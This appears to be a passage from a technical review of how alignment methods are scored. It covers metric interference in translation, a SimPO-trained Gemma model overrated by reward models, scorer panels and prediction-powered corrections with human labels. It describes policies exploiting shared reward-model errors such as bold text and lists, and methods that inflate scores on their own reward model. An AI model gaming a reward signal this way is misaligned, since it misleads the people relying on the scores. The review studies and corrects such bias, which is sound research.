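Machine translation researchers have a similar problem, because they use automatic metrics to evaluate translations and now also to select training data and choose among candidate translations. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term metric interference for using the same or related metrics in both tuning and evaluation. Interference is direct if the metric chooses among a system's outputs, as a reward model does in best-of-n sampling. It is indirect if the metric influences the system's weights through its training data or tuning, as in DPO or PPO. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort evaluation more.

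To test indirect interference, they trained a small language model on 80,000 translation examples selected from 10 million, either at random or using one of three metrics. Each metric generally gave its highest scores to the system trained on the examples selected with it. But for English to Chinese, most metrics scored every filtered system above the one trained on random examples. Filtering probably improved the translations, but the scores couldn't establish which filter worked best.

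To test direct interference, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence. A metric then scored each candidate using the other candidates as reference translations, and the one with the best average score was chosen. The table shows some of the English-to-Chinese results. COMET, BLEURT and XCOMET are neural networks trained to judge translations, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference.

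| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word at each step | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| Highest COMET score | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| Highest BLEURT score | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 |

COMET's gain of 1.16 points would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. XCOMET also rises, but BLEURT falls slightly and chrF falls a lot. The drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. On the other three language directions, however, both kinds of neural selection raised all the neural metrics.

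When a larger model replaced the smaller one and no metric was used to choose the translations, COMET and chrF agreed on whether an individual sentence's translation had improved in more than 70% of cases. When COMET was used to choose the translations, agreement fell to about 63%, and in about a third of cases the COMET score improved but the chrF score did not. Choosing with BLEURT distorted the relationship between COMET and chrF similarly but less strongly. BLEURT and COMET scores have a correlation of 0.75 on individual translations, so COMET was a poor independent check on a system built using BLEURT.

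The clearest evidence comes from the WMT24 translation competition. One system, Tower-v2, chose its translations with COMET. The organisers' automatic ranking, which used two other metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, placed Tower-v2 first on all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not rank it first on all of them.

Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each metric matched the human ranking in comparisons between Tower-v2 and the other systems. Their measure, which has a maximum of 1, considers both the order of two systems and the strength of the evidence for that order.

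| Evaluation method | All comparisons | Comparisons with high-quality systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which had chosen the translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust, the proposed correction | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching from COMET to another neural metric gave no improvement. Switching to chrF, which works on a different principle, gave much worse results because chrF measures translation quality poorly.

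MintAdjust estimates what COMET's scores would have been without interference, and needs no human labels:

1. Take translations from a system that didn't use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other metrics' scores.
3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the regression model's prediction in place of the actual COMET score.

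The prediction follows the other metrics, which should rise with COMET when quality improves but not when COMET rises because of errors that only it makes. But the other metrics share some of COMET's errors, so the correction is incomplete. With the main settings, the correction improved on raw COMET by 0.0001 over all comparisons and by 0.007 among high-quality systems. A version with different inputs and training systems reached 0.866, but this was the best of 18 combinations on the same test set.

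The experiments covered data filtering and choosing among candidates, but not preference optimisation. PPO can push a policy much harder towards a reward model's errors than filtering does, so the small effects of filtering are only weak evidence that PPO's effects would be small.

### An overvalued Gemma model

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, looked for reward models that overrate particular policies. They used five public reward models to score responses to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, then compared each policy's average score with its Chatbot Arena rating. Each reward model's averages correlated strongly with the Arena ratings, so the models generally gave higher scores to the policies that people preferred.

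One clear exception was gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained with SimPO, their variant of DPO. Some reward models scored it above much stronger models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it also had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. It ranked first on Chatbot Arena among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but its Arena rating in the study was 1216, below GPT-4o's 1285 and GPT-4o mini's 1272.

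Arena ratings are Elo ratings, as in chess, so the difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − model's rating) / 400))

Zhu and colleagues compare this with the win rate implied by the reward model, which is the average of σ(model's score − rival's score) over the prompts:

mismatch = |scored win rate − expected win rate| / max(expected win rate, 1 − expected win rate)

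If people would choose each model half the time but the reward model's scores imply a win rate of 0.8 for one of them, the mismatch is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The table shows the mismatch between the Gemma model and GPT-4o mini. The ratings imply that people would choose the Gemma model 42% of the time. The last column is calculated from the mismatch, assuming that each reward model overrated the Gemma model.

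| Reward model | Mismatch | Scored win rate of the Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.639 | 79% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3 8B) | 0.554 | 74% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 73% |
| GRM (Llama 3 8B) | 0.508 | 71% |
| BTRM (Qwen2 7B) | 0.162 | 51% |

Four of the five would put the Gemma model well ahead of GPT-4o mini, although people preferred GPT-4o mini.

The mismatch reflects the reward model's scale as well as its bias. Doubling every score would push the scored win rate further from 50% without changing which response wins. When one model is a clear favourite, the maximum mismatch also differs between overrating and underrating it. If the expected win rate is 0.9, overrating can produce a mismatch of at most 0.11, while underrating can produce as much as 1.

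### Shared error or style

The Gemma model's training data are a possible source of shared error. In the *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, Meng and colleagues name the training set as gemma2-ultrafeedback-armorm, in which ArmoRM chose the preferred responses. None of the five scorers is ArmoRM, but ArmoRM's average scores helped select most of the training data for the Skywork model, the scorer with the largest mismatch. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 59,539 training pairs were selected this way, keeping the top 30% of examples in mathematics and in programming and the top 10% of the rest.

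ArmoRM therefore influenced the training of both the Gemma model and the Skywork scorer. Its influence on the scorer was less direct, because it was used to select the scorer's training pairs, not to label which response in each pair was better, as was done for the Gemma model. ArmoRM's influence on Skywork also can't explain why the other reward models overrated the Gemma model, unless they have similar connections to ArmoRM.

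Zhu and colleagues also measured the mismatch for the Gemma model that Meng and colleagues started from. With the same Skywork scorer and the same rival, it was 0.155 before SimPO training and 0.639 after, so most of the overvaluation came from the preference training. Other policies showed a similar pattern. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection, small preference-optimised models took many of the top places, ahead of much larger commercial models. The researchers suggest that shared training methods or datasets are the cause.

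Style is the other likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues had the Gemma model and GPT-4o mini answer 20,000 prompts, and counted features in the responses that the Skywork scorer preferred and in those it rejected. Emojis were 2.38 times as common in the preferred responses, but there were only about 500 across all the responses, too few to account for much of the overvaluation. The preferred responses were only 5% longer, so length isn't a promising explanation either. Bold text was 1.24 times as common in the preferred responses and appeared often enough to matter, but the count doesn't show how much it added to the scores.

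The two explanations can both be true. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ArmoRM almost always scored the bold version of a response higher, so training on its preferences could have made the Gemma model use more bold text. A scorer that also overrates bold text would then give the model's responses inflated scores. The shared error would be a bias toward a style, and correcting for length or format might remove some of it.

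To correct a reward model, Zhu and colleagues add a constant to its scores for the overvalued policy's responses, chosen so that the scored win rate matches the expected one. They then relabel the pairs with the adjusted scores and train the reward model on them. This reduced the Skywork scorer's mismatch for the Gemma model from 0.639 to 0.03, and also brought its scores closer to the Arena ratings for two models not used in the correction. Training instead on about 55,000 ordinary Arena votes left the mismatch at 0.459. The correction needs a human rating for the overvalued policy, which researchers developing a new alignment method usually don't have.

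A different kind of judge can reveal the problem without such a rating. In another test, evaluators compared the Gemma model's responses to 1,000 prompts with DeepSeek-V3's. The reported mismatches imply that people would choose the Gemma model about 29% of the time. Skywork-Critic, a language model trained on preference data to compare responses, chose it 66% of the time. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason before answering, chose it 23% and 21% of the time.

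These results make shared error a likely cause of the overvaluation, but don't show how much of it came from ArmoRM. To find out, researchers could train the same Gemma model on the same responses, using labels from people or from a reward model unrelated to ArmoRM, and see whether the five scorers still overrate it.

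## Correcting the scores with human labels and further scorers

Adding scorers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove an error that they all share with the training reward model. In the best-of-16 example, real quality rose by 1.25 points, but a scorer whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the training reward model's measured a rise of 1.87. Three such scorers would each give 1.87, so averaging them wouldn't reduce the overestimate. Similarly, averaging five reward models in training didn't stop policies from writing lists.

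### What several scorers add

Suppose only one of the three scorers shares errors with the training signal, and its result is 1.87 while the other two results are both 1.25. The average of 1.46 hides this disagreement, while the separate results show which scorer to examine. Real reward models don't share a unit, so in practice researchers should compare each scorer's win rates or rankings, not its raw scores.

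Agreement between scorers is stronger evidence when the scorers are unrelated. If three scorers each pick the better response 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time when they make the same mistakes. Now suppose the scorers are ranking two equally good methods, and each scorer is equally likely to be biased towards either one. Three closely related scorers will almost always favour the same method. Three unrelated scorers will do so a quarter of the time, so even their unanimous agreement is fairly weak evidence.

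Researchers can use disagreement between the scorers to choose which responses to read. They can sort the prompts by how strongly the scorers differ about the two methods, read the top fifty pairs of responses, and look for a common feature such as refusals, tables or flattery.

### Three reward models beside three LLM judges

Azmat and colleagues at IBM ran both kinds of panel on the same responses. Three base models without alignment training responded to prompts from six benchmarks, and five other models then rewrote the responses to remove any harm. Two of the five were instruction-tuned models, and three were "aligners", small models trained to correct another model's output. Each panel compared each rewritten response with the original and decided by majority vote.

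Both panels ranked IBM's own granite-aligner first and the ethical-aligner last on all six benchmarks, and their full rankings matched on three. They disagreed most on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. The table shows how often each panel preferred the rewritten response on TruthfulQA, averaged over the three base models.

| Model that rewrote the response | LLM judges | Reward models |
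|---|---|---|
| granite-aligner | 99.5% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 95.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| w2s-aligner | 89.0% | 79.4% |
| ethical-aligner | 33.2% | 16.7% |

Llama 3 8B Instruct ranks second with the LLM judges and fourth with the reward models, possibly because the two panels used different criteria. The researchers prompted the LLM judges to pick the response that was free of harm, while a reward model scores a response as a whole. A false belief about history is usually harmless, so a response that repeats one could do better with the judges than with the reward models. Another possible explanation is that two of the three LLM judges were Llama models, which could outvote the third if they favoured Llama's style. Reading some of Llama's TruthfulQA responses would help to separate these explanations.

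The agreement on first place is less informative than it looks. The granite-aligner changes a response only if it detects harm. An unchanged response can't score higher than the original, so a win rate of 95% suggests that the calculation left unchanged responses out. If so, the granite-aligner was scored on a different and probably easier set of prompts than the other methods, and another panel would have repeated the result without showing that the prompts differed.

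The paper also measures agreement within each panel using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It reports 0.43 for the reward models and 0.28 for the LLM judges, and concludes that the reward models agree more. The detailed results suggest the opposite. Each panel has 90 separate values, one for each combination of base model, rewriting model and benchmark. The LLM judges' values average 0.28, matching their overall figure, but the reward models' values average 0.23, and none is higher than 0.42. The two overall figures were therefore probably calculated differently. Pooling all the responses can raise alpha, because agreement that one rewriting model is much worse than another then counts towards it.

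Alpha can also be low when judges agree on most pairs. Suppose two judges each prefer the rewritten response on 98% of pairs, and their exceptions never coincide. They agree on 96% of pairs, but alpha is about zero because chance alone would produce that much agreement. Azmat and colleagues found the lowest values for the most successful rewriting model and suggest that judges agree more when responses contain harm. The one-sided win rates could produce the same pattern.

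Even if these three reward models had agreed more, that would have been weak evidence that their scores were valid, because two are Skywork models and the third, INF-ORM, was trained on Skywork data.

### The objection that other reward models have other preferences

Some researchers argue against using an outside scorer. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes CARDS, which steers a language model without changing its weights. The model writes a short segment, stopping where it becomes uncertain about the next token, and a reward model scores the text so far. CARDS always keeps the segment if the score reaches a target, and otherwise usually discards it and tries again. The researchers evaluate the finished responses with the same reward model, saying that scores from other reward models "may not be informative" because preferences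 vary slightly between models.

They do report such scores in an appendix. Their main experiments pair a Llama base model with a Llama-based reward model and a Mistral base model with a Mistral-based one, and the appendix swaps the two reward models. The table shows the results for the Mistral base model. Of the rival methods, ARGS uses the reward model to choose each token, and RAIN has the language model evaluate its own text without a reward model.

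| Method | Mistral-based reward model (guided CARDS) | Llama-based reward model (swapped) | GPT-4's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 |
| PPO | 6.59 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| DPO | 5.23 | 6.05 | 7.25 |
| ARGS | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 |
| RAIN | 7.64 | 5.27 | 7.30 |
| CARDS | 12.49 | 6.14 | 7.65 |

CARDS leads the base model by 7.44 points on its own reward model and by 0.09 on the other. The swapped reward model also reverses the order of the remaining five, apart from a tie between DPO and the base model, a change too large to come from slight variations in preference.

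GPT-4's ranking is much closer to the Mistral-based reward model's, differing only in the order of PPO and RAIN. This partly supports Li and colleagues, since the Llama-based reward model may score these responses inaccurately. Alternatively, GPT-4 and the Mistral-based model may share a bias. The scores can't show which evaluator is wrong about ARGS, but people could find out by comparing a few hundred of its responses with the base model's.

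With the Llama base model, the swapped scores look more informative. All five methods still beat the base model, and 12 of the 15 pairs of methods keep their order. The main change is that RAIN, which never used a reward model, rises from third place to first, overtaking ARGS and CARDS. This would happen if ARGS and CARDS had raised their original scores by exploiting their reward model's errors. However, GPT-4 and Claude 3 both rate CARDS above RAIN, so CARDS's original lead over RAIN may be real.

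An outside scorer can be wrong, as the objection says, but that doesn't make the reward model inside the method a better judge. Li and colleagues set CARDS's target slightly above the score that ARGS had reached, to make sure CARDS beat the other methods on reward. The reward of 12.49 therefore shows that the search worked, but not that people would like the responses better. Li and colleagues also call CARDS's swapped scores "outstanding", which treats them as informative. Researchers who doubt an outside scorer should check its scores against human judgments.

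### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can use a small sample of human labels to correct a scorer's result as well as test it. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general method for sciences such as proteomics and astronomy, where a model can easily predict what is difficult to measure. An estimate from the measurements alone is valid but may be imprecise. Treating the predictions as measurements would make it precise but possibly wrong. Their method instead uses the measurements to estimate the predictions' average error and then subtracts it. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation for simple averages, calling it the "difference estimator".

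To estimate how often people prefer method A's response to method B's, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Score a large number N of response pairs and record how often A's response scores higher.
2. Draw n more pairs at random from the same source. Have people choose the better response in each, and score these pairs too.
3. On the n labelled pairs, subtract the people's win rate for A from the scorer's. This is the scorer's average error.
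4. Subtract that error from the scorer's win rate on the N pairs.

Let f be 1 if the scorer prefers A's response and 0 if it prefers B's, and let Y be the same for people. Then

corrected win rate = (mean of f over the N pairs) − (mean of f − Y over the n labelled pairs)

variance = Var(f − Y) / n + Var(f) / N

and the standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose the scorer rates A higher on 62% of 5,000 pairs. On 200 labelled pairs, it rates A higher on 61%, while people prefer A on 55%. The scorer overstates A's win rate by 6 points on the labelled pairs, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

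The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the scorer and people disagree about individual pairs. Suppose they disagree on 30% of the labelled pairs. The scorer wrongly scores A higher on 36 pairs and B higher on 24, which gives the 6-point error. Var(f − Y) is 0.30 − 0.06² = 0.296, and Var(f) is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. The standard error is √(0.296/200 + 0.236/5,000) = 3.9 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 55% with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/200) = 3.5 points, so including the scorer makes the estimate less precise.

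If they disagree on 10% of pairs, with 16 errors in A's favour and 4 in B's, the standard error falls to 2.3 points. In this example, the break-even disagreement rate is about 24%. Few of the scorers and judges in the earlier tests disagreed with people's choices that rarely.

The scorer's uncorrected 62% has a standard error of 0.7 points. Its interval, from 61% to 63%, would look far more precise than any of these results but would not contain the corrected figure.

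### What the correction assumes

The method can work even when the scorer is inaccurate and the researcher doesn't know why. A preference for bold text, an error shared with the training reward model and a faulty template all contribute to the scorer's average error, and the correction removes their combined effect. The method does have three requirements, however.

The labelled pairs must be a random sample of the same kind of pairs as the unlabelled ones. Labels from HH-RLHF, or from a comparison of two other methods, are unsuitable because the scorer's average error may be different there. Pairs that a researcher picked because several scorers disagreed about them are also unsuitable, although they are the most useful ones to read.

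A related problem arises when researchers use earlier votes to choose which pairs people see next, for example by sending more labellers to whichever contest looks closest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) says that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume this doesn't happen, and it develops a version for rankings that allows it.

The scorer must also be independent of the labelled data. If a researcher fine-tunes it on the 200 labelled pairs, its errors on those pairs will be unusually small, so the correction will be too small.

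Finally, the people who label the pairs must be the people whose preferences matter. If the labellers like confident wording more than the intended users do, the corrected win rate will reflect the labellers' taste.

Each pair of methods needs its own correction, since the scorer may overrate one method and not another. Five methods make ten pairs, which would take 2,000 labels at 200 per pair. If a paper's main claim is that its own method beats four others, only those four comparisons need labels, 800 in total.

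### Giving the scorer less weight

The basic method always applies the scorer's full correction, which is why a poor scorer can make the result worse than the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ:

corrected win rate = (people's win rate on the n pairs) + λ × (scorer's win rate on the N pairs − scorer's win rate on the n pairs)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the scorer. The weight that gives the smallest variance is

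λ = Cov(Y, f) / ( (1 + n/N) × Var(f) )

Researchers can estimate the scorer's weight from the same data. When its scores closely track people's choices, the covariance is large and the scorer gets more weight. If its scores are unrelated to people's choices, the weight is near zero. A scorer that reliably scores the wrong response higher gets a negative weight and still helps.

In the example with 30% disagreement, the covariance is 0.0945 and λ is 0.39. The corrected win rate is 55 + 0.39 × (62 − 61) = 55.4%. With 10% disagreement, λ is 0.79 and the corrected win rate is 55.8%. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points.

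| Estimate | 30% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Scorer with full weight | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Scorer with tuned weight | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prove that with large samples the tuned version is never less precise than using the labels alone. In their simulations, it behaved like the basic method when the predictions were accurate and like using the labels alone when they were very noisy. At noise levels in between, it did better than either. The proof doesn't cover very small samples, where the estimate of λ is noisy.

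*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) applies a similar idea to deciding whether a model meets a fixed quality requirement. Its method keeps reassessing the automatic evaluator as labels arrive and falls back on human data if the evaluator proves inaccurate.

### How many labels a scorer saves

Early work such as *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) adapted the tuned method to model evaluation, including comparisons like those Chatbot Arena collects. It also let the automatic evaluator give a probability for each answer instead of a single verdict, which suits reward models.

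Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the savings for win rates. They tested evaluators from a 2-billion-parameter reward model to GPT-4. For a reward model, they used the Bradley–Terry probability σ(A's score − B's score) instead of a simple win or loss. Their estimator is almost the same as the tuned version above, but they derive it from control variates, an older technique for reducing noise in simulations.

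They show that an evaluator saves a share ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is now the correlation between the evaluator's preferences and people's. This assumes that the evaluator can score many more pairs than people label. Without fine-tuning, evaluators saved at most 12.2% of the labels, which implies a correlation of 0.35. Fine-tuning an evaluator on existing human votes about other language models raised the maximum to 24.8%, which implies a correlation of 0.50.

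These savings are modest. An interval of ±5 points around a win rate of 55% takes about 380 human labels. Saving 12.2% would reduce that to about 334, and saving 24.8% would reduce it to about 286. In the worked example, 30% disagreement gives a saving of 15%, which is close to what researchers can expect. Disagreement of 10% would save 64%, far more than any evaluator in the study achieved.

Newer judges don't obviously change this. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to predict people's choices between language models' responses, and the predictions matched those choices 68.34% of the time. Part of the remaining 32% or so must come from disagreement among people.

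Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate the saving in advance by labelling a small random sample, calculating the correlation between the labels and the scorer's scores, and squaring it. If the result is 0.05, the scorer will add almost nothing to the estimate, and the money is better spent on labels. The scorer still costs little to run, though, and comparing its raw win rate with the corrected one shows how far off its other results could be.

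### What a paper should report

A paper that ranks alignment methods with an outside scorer should give readers enough information to check the ranking:

- The scorer's exact version and chat template, along with its base model, developer, preference datasets and labellers. "A Skywork reward model" could mean any of several models with different biases.
- Any link between the scorer and each compared method, including shared data and any part the scorer played in filtering data, choosing checkpoints or setting a target. If the researchers looked for links and found none, they should say so.
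- The raw difference in average score for each pair of methods, matched by prompt, with a 95% interval and the win rate. Publishing the score for every prompt lets others recalculate all three.
- Each method's average response length and the share of its responses that hit the length limit. If one method writes much more than another, the paper should also give the result with a correction for length.
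- The ranking from a second evaluator unrelated to the first, in its own column and not merged into a majority vote. If this is an LLM judge, readers also need its prompt.
- Human labels for a random sample of the compared methods' own responses. The paper should give the number of pairs, how often two raters agreed, how often the scorer agreed with them, and the corrected win rate with its interval.

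In the worked example with 30% disagreement, the last entry would give a win rate of 62% from the scorer on 5,000 pairs and 55% from people on 200 pairs. The tuned correction would give 55.4%, with an interval from 49% to 62%. The interval includes 50%, so the paper could not yet claim that people prefer method A.
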